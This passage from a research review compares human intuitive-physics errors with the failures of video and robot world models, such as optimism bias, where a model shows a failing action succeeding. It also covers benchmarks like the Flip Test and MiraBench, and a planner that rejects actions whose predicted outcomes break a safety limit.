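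These errors may be weak evidence of how people predict real events. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding*, a review, reports that later researchers attributed them to the demands of the experiments, or found people's predictions nearly optimal for most purposes. Bass and colleagues add that many such errors may arise because people saw a still picture or read a description instead of watching the objects move.

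*Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020) reports a different error with moving scenes. Sixty people watched the first 0.7 seconds of clips in which a pink sphere fell towards a hole in a grassy field while a cannonball flew towards the sphere. They saw each of eight scenes twice, some time apart. One time, they judged how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass. The other time, they judged how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass.

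The second answer should not be higher than the first, because whenever both events happen, the sphere ends up on the grass. But on average it was higher, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. The same pattern appeared in two further experiments.

| Scene | People | Single event | Both events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannonball and falling sphere | 60 | 37.4% | 44.7% |
| The same scenes, with three different wordings | 180 | 39.4% | 46.5% |
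| Two balls flying towards a bucket | 100 | 33.1% | 43.2% |
| A ball that may bounce off a board into a tube | 100 | 31.0% | 34.7% |
| A still tower with one block of unknown weight | 100 | 40.0% | 44.8% |

The second experiment tested whether people had misread the question, for example by taking "and" to mean "or". In one version, people judged how likely it was that "both will happen", and the error was about as large as before.

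Someone who counts the outcomes of complete simulations can't make this error, however noisy the simulations are. If both events happen in 45 of 100 runs, the sphere ends up on the grass in at least 45. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues therefore see their findings as a serious challenge to the theory, although they allow that people might simulate the scene and then combine the runs in a biased way.

*A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found the conjunction fallacy in some new set-ups but not in others. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) describes two more errors that a faithful simulation shouldn't produce. People lost track of which object was which, and they often reversed the order of events.

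### Simulating only part of a scene

Bass and colleagues replied that people do simulate the scene, but sometimes leave out objects that the question doesn't mention. A question about the cannonball makes people include it. If the question mentions only the sphere and the grass, they include the cannonball with some probability *s*, and their average answer is:

*P*(grass) = *s* × *P*(grass, cannonball included) + (1 − *s*) × *P*(grass, no cannonball)

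Suppose the sphere is falling towards the hole and the cannonball has an 80% chance of hitting it. The sphere has a 90% chance of landing on the grass after a hit, but only 5% otherwise. The chance of both a hit and a landing on the grass is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. A complete simulation puts the chance of landing on the grass at 73%, because the sphere occasionally lands there without a hit. A simulation without the cannonball puts it at 5%. If *s* is 0.87, the average answer is about 64%, which is lower than the 72% for both events.

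The same model predicts no fallacy if the sphere starts above the grass. The sphere would then probably land on the grass whether or not the cannonball hit it, so leaving out the cannonball would barely lower the answer.

To test this, Bass and colleagues showed 60 people 15 scenes with different starting positions and cannonball paths. Across all scenes, people rated the two events together as 5.9 percentage points less likely than the grass alone, so there was no overall fallacy. In the four scenes most like the original ones, they rated the two events together as 9.0 points more likely. The model fitted best when it was set so that people included the cannonball 87% of the time, and its predictions closely followed the differences between scenes (*r* = 0.91). This is good evidence because the researchers fitted only *s* and took the other probabilities from participants' answers to separate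 questions.

The account is incomplete, because people committed the fallacy in some scenes where the model predicted little or none. The model also doesn't cover the still tower, where the extra detail was a block's weight rather than a second moving object. Bass and colleagues suggest that partial simulation might also explain people's errors about McCloskey's falling object, if they leave out its horizontal speed, but the researchers did not test this.

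Leaving out the cannonball resembles the football fans' focalism, and it can make people miss a danger. For example, a warehouse worker might imagine stepping into an aisle but leave out an approaching forklift. Imagining the step more times won't help if the worker leaves out the forklift every time, but asking the worker about the forklift might.

Researchers also disagree about how often people simulate at all. In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (2015), Davis and Marcus argue that researchers overstate the role of simulation because most experiments ask for predictions about fully specified scenes. Outside the laboratory, people often have only partial information. Someone can know that marbles will stay in a sealed jar, for instance, without simulating how each one will roll. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* notes that simplified simulations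 can reproduce people's errors, but that general rules about how objects behave might work about as well. According to *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, some recent experiments favour simpler shortcuts over simulation.

### Early tests of video models

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced the Physics-IQ benchmark in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, from three angles and in two takes. Each model received either a single frame or up to three seconds of video and had to generate the next five seconds. The score measured how well the generated video matched the real one in where, when and how much movement occurred, and in its pixels. A score of 100 meant the generated video was as close to the real one as two real takes were to each other.

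VideoPoet scored highest of the eight models, at 29.5. Some failures suggested that the models were reproducing familiar images. When a burning match went into a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 added a candle, and the match lit it. In early trials, Lumiere turned a red pool table green, the more common colour.

These models are now long out of date. Later in 2025, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, by Su, LeGris and colleagues, reported how well four other models distinguished possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. The four models either predict an internal summary of the hidden parts of a video, instead of drawing them, or are closely related to models that do. A model was right if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video than for the possible one. The models were right 50% to 54% of the time, about the same as guessing,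 while people in an earlier study were right 96% of the time.

More training video hardly helped. A model trained on over 1.7 million hours scored 52%, and one trained on 472 hours from cameras worn by three young children scored 50%. But children see far more than 472 hours, and they also learn by moving and handling things.

### The Flip Test

The most recent evidence comes from the Flip Test, which Luo and colleagues gave to 11 video models. The test has 300 pairs of images that lead to opposite outcomes, covering 25 tasks such as predicting whether a ball will drop through a pipe that is only slightly wider or narrower than the ball. Half the pairs come from a physics simulator, and the rest show realistic scenes, mostly edited photographs or staged synthetic images.

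The best model scored 18.3% overall, the average of 31.3% on the realistic pairs and 5.3% on the simulated ones. Realistic images often contain familiar clues, such as a cup hanging well over a table edge, while the scenes in a simulated pair differ only in the measurement that decides the outcome.

The video models did worse than guessing overall, mainly because they tended to show the same outcome in both videos of a pair, which guarantees one error. The best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, showed the same outcome in 100 of the 150 simulated pairs. It showed opposite outcomes in 12 pairs, 8 correctly and 4 the wrong way round. The other 38 pairs had videos that were unclear or whose outcome the judges disagreed about.

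The judges were two other AI models, and any disagreement between them counted as a failure, which lowered the scores somewhat. One judge agreed with human labels on 79% of a sample of videos. Errors of this size could shift the scores but are too small to explain the gap between the video models and the systems that answered in text.

A model could also pass some pairs by changing its prediction whenever the picture changes. To check for this, Luo and colleagues made sets of four images that changed in equal steps, such as a box moving towards and then over a table edge. Only the middle step changed whether the box would fall. The video models changed their predictions about as often on the other steps as on the middle one. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, changed its answer on 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the others.

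In the most detailed test, Luo and colleagues moved objects through 30 positions on either side of the tipping point. The three video models' predictions hardly changed with position, even at the ends of the range, where the answer was clearest. Two vision-language models' predictions did change, but both models began predicting the event too early.

Luo and colleagues then tried three ways of using one vision-language model, Gemini 4 Argon. It got 74.2% of these images right when it answered directly, and over 99% when it first wrote code to measure the image. Adding a physics simulation to the measurements changed only 4 of 761 predictions, 3 of them for the better. Measuring the scene was therefore harder for the model than working out the physics. This may not hold for longer chains of events, since each Flip Test task depends on a single factor and the objects are mostly rigid.

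### Common patterns and contrary evidence

A single image doesn't show everything that determines what happens next. For example, two balls can look identical even though one is much bouncier. A model then has to watch the objects to learn how they behave, and it may predict wrongly if they behave differently from what it usually saw in training.

Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*. A "prior" is what a model expects before it sees the present evidence. In their benchmark, TailWorld, a moving disc can hit a pillar that also moves. The objects always look the same, but their bounciness and relative mass vary. A model first watches a demonstration collision. It then sees half a second of a new scene that follows the same physical rule. The clip ends before any collision, and the model predicts the next five seconds.

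For each new scene, Xiao and colleagues calculated one future under the demonstrated rule and another under a rule that was common in training. Rare rules always made up 5% of the training samples, while the common rule made up 5%, 20% or 80%. This design separates the effect of seeing the common rule often from the effect of seeing too few rare cases.

The paper's title is broader than its evidence. When the demonstration showed a rare rule, an existing model called MaNGO made predictions closer to the common rule. But Xiao and colleagues show this drift only in example trajectories, and MaNGO predicts object paths, not video. Cosmos, the video model in the same comparison, also got the collision wrong, but they don't show that it drifted towards the common rule. They had not trained it on the benchmark's data, so there was no reason to expect it to favour that rule.

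Expecting the common rule is reasonable when the evidence is weak. It becomes an error when the demonstration is clear enough to identify the rare rule. Xiao and colleagues' own method, RIFT, makes this trade-off explicit by choosing the rule with the lowest value of:

*E* − *τ* log *n*

Here, *E* measures how badly the rule explains the demonstration, *n* is how often the rule appeared in training, and *τ* sets how much that frequency counts. If one rule is 16 times as common as another, the rarer rule is preferred only if its *E* is lower by more than about 2.8*τ*. Setting *τ* to zero removes the preference for common rules.

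In the two-dimensional scenes, RIFT's average position error was about 9 cm, compared with 18 cm for MaNGO. The two methods differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from controlling the preference for common rules. When Xiao and colleagues removed parts of RIFT one at a time, removing the step that adjusts the rule to fit the demonstration reduced accuracy the most.

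Preferring common rules is dangerous because many accidents happen under unusual conditions. For example, a driving model trained mostly on dry roads might see one car slide on ice and still predict that the next one will stop normally.

### Physical variables inside video models

A physics engine stores a few quantities, such as each object's position and velocity, and uses them for every prediction. If video models did the same, they would share at least part of the mechanism that Battaglia and colleagues proposed for people.

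In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for such quantities in video encoders, which turn a video into an internal representation. They trained small programs to read information from each layer of the network. The programs could first tell possible events from impossible ones about a third of the way through the network, with roughly 85% to 95% accuracy. An object's direction of motion became readable at about the same depth.

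In the encoders, information about the direction of motion was almost entirely separate from information about whether an event was possible, and the two overlapped no more than random representations would. A physics engine would use the direction to judge whether the event was possible. Direction was also spread over dozens of dimensions. When Joseph and colleagues altered one dimension to change the encoded direction, the result was still more than 80 degrees from the target. Altering all the relevant dimensions brought it within half a degree.

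Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoders use separate representations for separate tasks. This fits the view that physical judgement relies on heuristics, or shortcuts, better than the view that it relies on a physics engine. It is therefore evidence against the proposal that people and machines both use a physics engine. It would support a different similarity only if people also rely mainly on heuristics, which is disputed. The encoders represent direction somewhat as the brain's visual areas do, but people and models that encode motion similarly may still make different errors when they predict what will happen.

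The study also doesn't explain the Flip Test failures, because it covers encoders, not models that generate video. It does show that a network can contain physical information without using it well. Information about impossible events was clearest in the middle layers and weakened towards the output. This weakening might help explain why related models did so badly in Su and colleagues' test, which relied on the models' prediction errors, but that test also used different, more complex videos.

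### Whether the causes match

People and video models can both wrongly predict that a box will stay on a table. Researchers attribute people's errors to noise, limited capacity or heuristics, and video models' errors mainly to learned patterns of appearance. Each cause implies a different way to reduce the error.

If noise causes the errors, people should make fewer mistakes when the box is further from the tipping point, as in the example with the blocks. The video models' predictions, however, stayed flat across the whole range. Gemini 4 Argon came closer to the pattern expected from noise. It was correct more than 90% of the time far from the tipping point, but only 38% of the time right beside it. Random noise alone would give about 50% there, so this model also had a consistent bias. It predicted movement too often on two of the tasks, and on another it wrongly called collapsing towers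 stable.

If partial simulation is the cause, mentioning the neglected detail should help. People seem to include the cannonball when a question refers to it. The Flip Test's instructions for the simulated box said that the outcome depended on how far the box overhung, but no video model solved any of those pairs. Luo and colleagues did not test a version without this hint, so it may still have helped a little.

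Reliance on common patterns is the most plausible shared cause of people's and video models' errors. Someone who expects a ball to bounce as balls usually do is using a heuristic, and MaNGO's drift towards the common rule looks similar. Researchers could test whether the two errors respond to the same changes by showing people TailWorld's demonstrations and varying how often they had seen each rule beforehand. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues tested people on their scenes.

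The video models' errors also have no consistent direction. On one simulated pair, six of the eleven models showed the box falling both times. On another, seven showed the ball dropping through the pipe both times, although the ball was too wide in one of the images. A simulation check that relied on such models might block a safe action in one task and approve a dangerous one in another.

### Why a realistic video is weak evidence

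A video of a box falling off a table can look perfectly natural even if the box in the original image would have stayed put. To be an accurate forecast, the video has to show what would happen from that particular starting point, not just movement that looks plausible. Luo and colleagues argue that next-frame prediction, as researchers currently set it up, doesn't force a model to work out the precise physical state, because most of the picture looks the same whatever the outcome.

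A video's realism is evidence that its forecast is right only if wrong videos look realistic less often than correct ones. Suppose 90% of a model's correct videos look realistic. If 90% of its wrong videos do too, looking realistic is no evidence that a forecast is right. If only 45% of the wrong ones do, looking realistic doubles the odds that the forecast is right.

Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy, although eight video models are too few to rule out a moderate one. They measured realism by asking another AI model to pick out the generated video from a pair. That model did worst on Sora's videos, identifying them 55.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. But Sora also had the lowest physics score, 10.0, partly because it often cut to a new camera view, which the benchmark penalised even though a cut isn't a physical error.

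Someone reviewing a predicted video before a robot acts would therefore learn more by making a small change to the starting image that should alter the outcome, then checking whether the video changes too. This check matters especially for robot models that show a failing action as a success, because the false success may look as convincing as a real one.

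## Robot and driving models that show failing actions succeeding

A robot's world model can predict the video its camera would record if the robot made a given series of movements. If the robot is carrying an object to a shelf and its hand opens halfway there, the video should show the object falling. Many current models show it arriving on the shelf anyway. Driving models make a similar error. When their prediction starts half a second before a real crash, they often predict a safe outcome.

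Researchers use the term optimism bias when a model predicts success for actions that fail. A simulation check can't catch these actions, because it blocks only what the model predicts will go badly. The main cause seems to be training data with few failures. Adding failures to the data reduces the bias but can increase false alarms.

### How a model can ignore the action

Engineers train robot models mostly on recordings of successful tasks, and often filter out the failures. In such recordings, a scene with an apple near a robot's hand nearly always ends with the apple in its crate. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, a test of robot world models, suggest that a model trained this way combines two factors:

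*p*(video | scene, action) ∝ *p*₁(video | scene) × *p*₂(video | scene, action)

The first factor is what usually follows such a scene, and the second adjusts for the particular action. Suppose the chance of success based on the scene alone is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. The robot's grip is far too loose, but the model weights this as only 4-to-1 evidence of failure. The odds fall to 19 to 4, which is still an 83% chance of success. If the model had weighted the loose grip as 1,000-to-1 evidence of failure, the chance of success would have been about 2%.

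Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove that if each scene in the training data appears with only one action, a model that uses only the scene can fit the recorded outcomes as well as one that also uses the action. But if a scene appears twice, once with an action that succeeds and once with one that fails, the best prediction a model can make without using the action is a 50% chance of success for both. A model that uses the action can predict close to 100% for the first and 0% for the second.

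The proof doesn't show that real models ignore actions. A network might still learn from other scenes what a loose grip does.

### Six ways to spoil an action

MiraBench alters a successful sequence of robot commands so that it would fail, but keeps the starting image the same. It defines optimism bias as the probability that the predicted video shows success when the action would fail. Failure preservation is one minus this probability, so a higher score is better.

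| Fault | Change to the commands |
|---|---|
| Weak grip | Halve the left hand's commands from 40% of the way through |
| Early release | Cut the left hand's commands to 2% of their size between 40% and 80% |
| Slip while carrying | Run the left hand's commands early, by a quarter of the sequence, so it opens before the arm arrives |
| Shaking on contact | Add three cycles of shaking to both arms between 25% and 70% |
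| Tilted wrist | Turn the wrist joints by 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) between 15% and 85% |
| Overshoot | Enlarge the left arm's movement by 30% between 10% and 75% |

Some models take written instructions instead of motor commands, so the researchers described the fault to them in words, for example that the robot uses "only 0.1 newton of grip force".

The researchers tested 12 model configurations, some of which were the same model at a different size or with a different kind of input. AI judges scored the videos, and the researchers checked the judges against 16,704 human annotation decisions on 906 videos. To detect optimism bias, a judge compared late frames from the spoiled and normal predictions. If the object was in much the same place or state in most of them, the judge concluded that the model had ignored the fault. Its verdicts matched the human labels in 87.8% of clear cases.

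### Better at tasks, worse at failures

The table shows results for eight of the configurations. "Further trained" means trained on additional demonstrations for the GR-1, a humanoid robot.

| Model | Input | Normal tasks completed | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo-2B | Motor commands | 14.0% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo-2B, further trained | Motor commands | 92.0% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo-14B | Motor commands | 18.0% | 12.8% |
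| DreamDojo-14B, further trained | Motor commands | 92.0% | 12.8% |
| Cosmos-GR1-14B | Motor commands | 54.0% | 15.4% |
| Cosmos-GR1-14B | Written instructions | 76.0% | 30.8% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Written instructions | 100.0% | 35.9% |
| Wan 2.1 | Written instructions | 58.0% | 87.2% |

Further training made DreamDojo-2B much better at showing normal tasks completed, but it preserved fewer than half as many failures as before. The 14-billion-parameter DreamDojo models preserved even fewer. Kling showed every normal task completed but preserved only about a third of the failures. A developer who tested these models only on actions that should succeed would not notice that they often show failing actions succeeding.

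The exact scores are less reliable. Most of the percentages are consistent with 39 test cases per model, which would mean DreamDojo-2B's score fell from 19 cases to 9. The judge also checked only whether the spoiled video resembled the normal one, not whether it showed success. A model that generates erratic videos can therefore score well because its two videos differ for reasons unrelated to the fault. DreamDojo-2B failed most normal tasks before its further training, so some of its original 48.7% may have come from such differences.

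The benchmark also assumes that every spoiled action fails. When Xu and colleagues carried out 1,680 actions with the same six kinds of fault on a simulated robot, 1,196 still succeeded. A weak grip caused no failures in 56 attempts at a severity of 0.4 and 40 failures in 56 attempts at 0.6. MiraBench used a severity of 0.5. Its actions may have failed more often than Xu's because the robots and tasks differed, but the benchmark may still have counted some correct predictions of success as bias.

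### Repairing a model with executed failures

Xu and colleagues avoid this problem in their repair method, CureWM, by carrying out every spoiled action. They take a successful demonstration, choose a moment to intervene, and apply one of the six faults at several severities, leaving all earlier commands unchanged. They run each version from the same starting point, in simulation or on a real robot, and record whether it succeeds. Finally, they train an existing model further on its original data plus the failures and the spoiled actions that still succeeded. They don't change the model's design or training objective.

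Xu and colleagues tested this on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in four groups. The model, Cosmos Policy, gives each action a value that reflects how likely it is to succeed, and they counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. Optimism is the share of failing actions valued above 0.5, and false alarms are the share of successful actions valued at 0.5 or below. AUROC again measures discrimination, and guessing would score 0.5. Each cell gives the result for a comparison model trained for the same length of time on the original data, then the result for CureWM.

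| Task group | Optimism | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

All the spoiled actions used for training came from LIBERO-Goal, so the smaller improvements on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object show that the benefit partly carried over to other tasks. The 30.2% is from the best of four training runs, which averaged 38%.

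Suppose a robot considers 1,000 actions, of which 50 would fail, and the LIBERO-Goal rates apply. A simulation check using the comparison model would approve about 40 of the 50 failing actions and block about 295 of the 950 good ones. With CureWM, the check would approve only 15 failing actions but block 361 good ones. Blocking more good actions to prevent more failures is clearly worthwhile if a failure means a broken arm, but perhaps not if it means a dropped sponge.

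The repair also helped with some faults more than others. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips but did not improve for shaking on contact. For tilted wrists it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but false alarms nearly doubled, from 35% to 68%. The comparison model already scored 0.88 on overshoots, so its predictions depended at least partly on actions.

Xu and colleagues also left out one fault at a time during training. In models that had never trained on tilted wrists, optimism about that fault rose from 58% to 70% on one of two test sets. Adding failures to the training data can therefore leave models too optimistic about the kinds of failure it still lacks.

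### Why pessimism is not accuracy

On LIBERO-10, the model predicted failure for almost every action. It therefore predicted success for only 2.5% of failing actions, but it also predicted failure for 99.4% of successful ones. About 350 of its 679 predictions of failure were correct, or 52%. Since 52% of all the actions failed, a warning from the model carried no information about whether an action would fail.

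The model already behaved this way before the repair. This may be because its training target for a successful action shrinks by 1% for each step remaining before the task is complete. At 69 or more steps from completion, the target is below 0.5 even if success is certain, and LIBERO-10 consists of long tasks. Lowering the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it wouldn't make the model useful, because an AUROC of 0.493 means that failing actions received values about as high as successful ones.

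Training can also make a model seem better at recognising failures when it is undervaluing successes too. Xu and colleagues trained one version with every spoiled action labelled as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. On the failures in its training data, this version was less optimistic than CureWM (10.3% against 16.9%). But it had also learned to give successful actions an average value of only 0.147. On new LIBERO-Goal actions, its values for successes and failures differed by an average of 0.103, compared with 0.282 for CureWM.

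### Tests on a physical arm

Xu and colleagues then repaired a video model, Ctrl-World, for a real robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. They trained CureWM on 90 failed attempts, 24 spoiled attempts that succeeded and 31 normal successes. They trained the comparison model for the same length of time on the 31 normal successes alone. A program scored each prediction by measuring whether the end of the predicted video was closer to a recording of the failed attempt or to one of a success.

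Across two rounds of testing, the comparison model's predictions looked more like success than failure for 27 of 30 failing actions. CureWM's predictions did so for 10. AUROC for detecting failures rose from 0.67 to 0.90.

Three people who had not worked on the project also judged videos from the first round, without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, they saw success in 8 of 15 videos of failing actions from the model before repair and in none from CureWM. The program had counted 13 and 6, so it overstated how often each model showed failing actions succeeding, but the human judgments also showed an improvement after the repair.

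CureWM had more varied training data than the comparison model, which could explain some of the difference. Adding only the 24 spoiled successes to the comparison model's data left its first-round optimism at 15 out of 15, so the failures probably mattered most. Training on failures with cups did not fix the model's predictions for picking up cubes, which required failure data from that task.

Better predictions did not reliably make robots act better. Cosmos Policy both predicts outcomes and chooses the robot's actions, so training it on failures may teach it to repeat them. In RoboCasa, a simulation of household tasks, 5,000 steps of training with failed grasps slightly improved failure detection but cut successful drawer openings from 28 to 17 out of 30. Longer training raised the number to 26. Using the repaired model's predictions to pick the best of several candidate actions had no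 statistically significant benefit.

### Which failures to add

Xu and colleagues compared training a model on 140 of a robot's own mistakes with training it on 140 spoiled demonstrations, keeping the rest of the training the same. The model's average value gap between successes and failures was 0.014 after training on the robot's mistakes and 0.124 after training on the spoiled demonstrations. This fits the idea that a model learns most from seeing different actions lead to different results from the same starting point. But the test actions had the same six faults as the spoiled demonstrations, which gave training on those demonstrations an advantage.

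Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, produced failures in simulation by shifting or rotating the robot's grasp, or by changing when the hand closed. Before training on these failures, they found that existing models tended to leave an object where it was when a hand pushed or tilted it, an error that isn't quite optimism. Of the five models they tested, the best predicted objects' motion only 10.4% more accurately than repeating the first frame, and two did worse than repeating it.

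Training with simulated failures and successes, along with extra guidance on how objects' surfaces moved, cut this error by 28.2% for Cosmos3 Nano but raised it from 9.57 to 11.62 pixels for DreamDojo. Zhao and colleagues also found that Cosmos3 Nano learned from failed contacts how objects react to being knocked, while successful grasps were better for learning how a held object stays put.

Optimism bias also distorts tests of robot control programs, which developers increasingly run inside world models instead of on real robots. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted with actual success rates in 24 conditions. For its baseline model, the fitted line was:

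predicted rate = 0.919 × actual rate + 0.087

A program that always failed would appear to succeed about 9% of the time, while one that always succeeded would score about right, so the bias inflates the scores of the worst programs most. Training on what would have happened under alternative actions reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

*WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that a model could match a program's success rate without showing the right failures. In one example, the robot failed while putting an object down, but the model showed it failing while carrying the object. An engineer relying on that video would try to fix the wrong movement.

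### Driving models trained on safe driving

Driving data also contains few crashes, and the drivers who record it usually brake or swerve in time. Dangerous situations in the recordings therefore tend to end safely, and a model can learn to predict that they will.

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by adding about 88,000 clips from a driving simulator to more than 4 million clips of real driving. In some of the simulated clips, a program chose the car's steering and speed at random, which caused collisions and made the car drive off the road.

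They then used the model to choose between two driving programs' planned paths in 300 difficult scenes where one program succeeded and the other failed. The chosen paths scored 74.1 on a measure that combines safety, progress and comfort, compared with 69.7 when the model had trained without simulator clips. Perfect choices would have scored 94.2. Vista, an earlier model trained on real driving, scored 59.2, below the 66.8 from averaging the two programs. The simulator clips also included careful driving, so the results don't show how much of the 4.4-point gain came from the dangerous clips.

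*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests the bias more directly. The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes and gave each model one frame from shortly before the impact and the path the car took. With a frame from half a second before impact, Vista predicted a collision in 9% of scenes and GEM, another existing model, in 12%. The researchers' own model, trained on both routine driving and accident videos, predicted a collision in 86%.

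The existing models omitted the crash from their videos in several ways. Most often, the predicted car left its given path, for example by braking. This is the clearest sign in these studies of a model overriding an action to produce the usual ending. In other videos, the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing, or a van in the car's path vanished.

To check whether the new model had merely learned that dashcam footage from this collection ends in crashes, the researchers gave it safe clips from the same collection. It predicted collisions in 8% of these clips, compared with 2% for the existing models. On ordinary driving from another dataset, no model exceeded 1%. The new model's predictions therefore depended on the situation as well as the type of footage, although its familiarity with the collection may still have given it some advantage.

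The researchers also had a person drive a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart in six trials. The models later chose whether to continue or brake at ten moments from each trial. Before the dummy began to cross, Vista was right every time and the new model 90% of the time. Once the dummy was crossing, Vista chose to brake in 30% of cases, while the new model always did. In all three of its errors, the new model chose to brake slightly too early.

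A driving model can also miss a danger because its input contains no evidence of it, rather than because its training data was safe. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on predicting what would have happened in a recorded drive if the car had moved differently. In one case, the model's version left out a red car that had emerged from a side street, because the model had been given only the frames from before the red car appeared. Supplying evidence from the later frames recovered much of what was missing, without any new training. That remedy works for investigating an accident afterwards, but not for a check that has to run before the car moves, when there are no later frames to use.

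### How far this resembles human optimism

People who commit the planning fallacy are too optimistic, as these models are, but the causes seem nearly opposite. People neglect how similar plans turned out, whereas the models' predictions rely on how similar scenes turned out and don't adequately reflect the details of the action. In effect, the predictions are an outside view based on a record with the failures removed.

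People can correct optimistic forecasts by drawing on memories of finishing late, as Buehler's participants did. A model trained almost entirely on successes has few failures to draw on, so it needs new data. Calvin's rats resemble such a model more closely than Buehler's participants do, since they ran past the motionless robot as usual until it first attacked.

Cosmos-GR1-14B preserved twice as many failures with written instructions as with motor commands. The instructions described what was going wrong, which is a little like asking a person to imagine failure in advance, but the model still missed more than two-thirds of the failures. A person would probably make that mistake less often, although none of these studies asked people to predict the same scenes.

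People are more likely to make the same error as the models when their own experience also lacks failures. For example, a driver who has often overtaken on a blind bend without meeting another car has experience much like Vista's training data. Hearing about drivers who crashed there might reveal the danger, but thinking harder about that experience wouldn't.

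## A planner that rejects actions with unsafe predicted outcomes

A simulation check is hard to evaluate because the actions it rejects never happen. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested a check in artificial systems, where a computer can calculate the true result of every action, including the rejected ones. With the best world model, the check prevented about three-quarters of the avoidable violations in small systems and about 60% in larger ones.

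Such a check can also fail because a planner that picks the best-looking of many actions tends to pick one whose harm the model has underestimated. This effect is known as model exploitation. Engineers try to limit it by distrusting predictions on which several models disagree, but this doesn't work when all the models make the same mistake.

### The reject-or-defer algorithm

Madapathi's motivating example is a software agent that changes a database and silently removes a rule that other programs depend on. The change works, but the harm appears a step or two later.

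The artificial systems reproduce this delay. Each has 10 or 20 variables, and at every step each variable takes a new value that depends on some of the others, plus random noise. An action sets one variable to a chosen value, and the effects then spread. The planner tries to raise one variable, the goal variable, while another, the safety variable, must stay below a limit. Madapathi chose the variable with the most direct and indirect causes as the safety variable, so a model had to follow an action's effects through the system.

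The planner receives six candidate actions and works through these steps:

1. Simulate each candidate for three steps, acting at the first step and doing nothing afterwards.
2. Discard any candidate whose predicted rollout breaks the safety limit at any step.
3. If no candidate remains, defer.
4. Otherwise, choose the remaining candidate with the best predicted result for the goal.

The second step resembles aversive pruning, since the planner rejects any candidate that breaks the limit, whatever its later gains. In a quarter of the 300 test episodes for each system, every candidate was unsafe and the planner should have deferred. In the others, at least one safe candidate reached the goal. A planner that always deferred would never choose an unsafe action, so Madapathi also recorded how often each planner reached the goal. A planner could do so safely in at most 75% of episodes.

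### Scoring the violations

Some systems are harder than others. Even a planner that knew the true equations chose an unsafe action in 4% to 16% of episodes, because it started from a noisy reading and couldn't foresee the random noise. A planner that assumed its actions would change nothing did so in 27% to 39%. Madapathi therefore placed each model's violation rate, *v*, on a scale between these two:

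score = (*v* − *v* with perfect knowledge) / (*v* with no model − *v* with perfect knowledge)

Suppose the violation rate is 10% with perfect knowledge, 30% with no model and 15% with the tested model. The score is (15 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.25, so a quarter of the avoidable violations remain.

### Results

The most successful model, which Madapathi calls factored, has a separate small network for each observed variable and learns which other variables affect it. Three rival models each use a single network to predict everything. Madapathi tested the rivals as trained and also with a "wrapper", which directly set the chosen variable to its new value so the rival didn't have to predict it. The wrapper made every rival safer on average, and the best rival in each row of the table used it.

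| Test | Factored model | Best rival | Paired runs in which the factored model was safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, actions that set one | 0.25 | 0.31 | 8 of 15 |
| 20 variables, actions that set one | 0.41 | 0.53 | 4 of 6 |
| 10 variables, actions that set two | 0.18 | 0.28 | 13 of 15 |

Only the last row shows a clear advantage over the best rival. The gap in the first row is within the noise. The second row is based on only two systems, and the average gap between paired runs was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.12.

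The normalized scores also make the gaps look larger than they are in practice. On the small systems, the factored model chose an unsafe action in 14.0% of episodes, compared with 15.1% for the best rival. On the larger systems, the rates were 18.1% and 19.5%. These figures are averages of the rates for the individual systems.

In the last row, the actions set two variables at once, which never happened in training. The factored model had learned separately how each variable responds to its causes, so it could combine those responses for a new pair. It also reached the goal in 73% of episodes on the small systems, so its safety didn't come from deferring too often.

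The tests favoured the factored model, as Madapathi acknowledges, because the artificial systems work exactly as it assumes. The model correctly identified every connection between variables in all 15 runs on the small systems, so giving it the true connections in advance barely changed its score of 0.24 there. Most of its remaining errors came from imprecise estimates of how strongly the variables affect each other and noise in the starting reading.

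### Why learned latent variables did worse

Many world models compress each observation into latent variables, which are internal quantities the network learns, and predict how those will change instead of predicting the observed variables directly. Madapathi's model did much worse when it used latent variables. It scored 0.68 on the small systems and 0.90 on the larger ones, and a score of 1 is no better than having no model.

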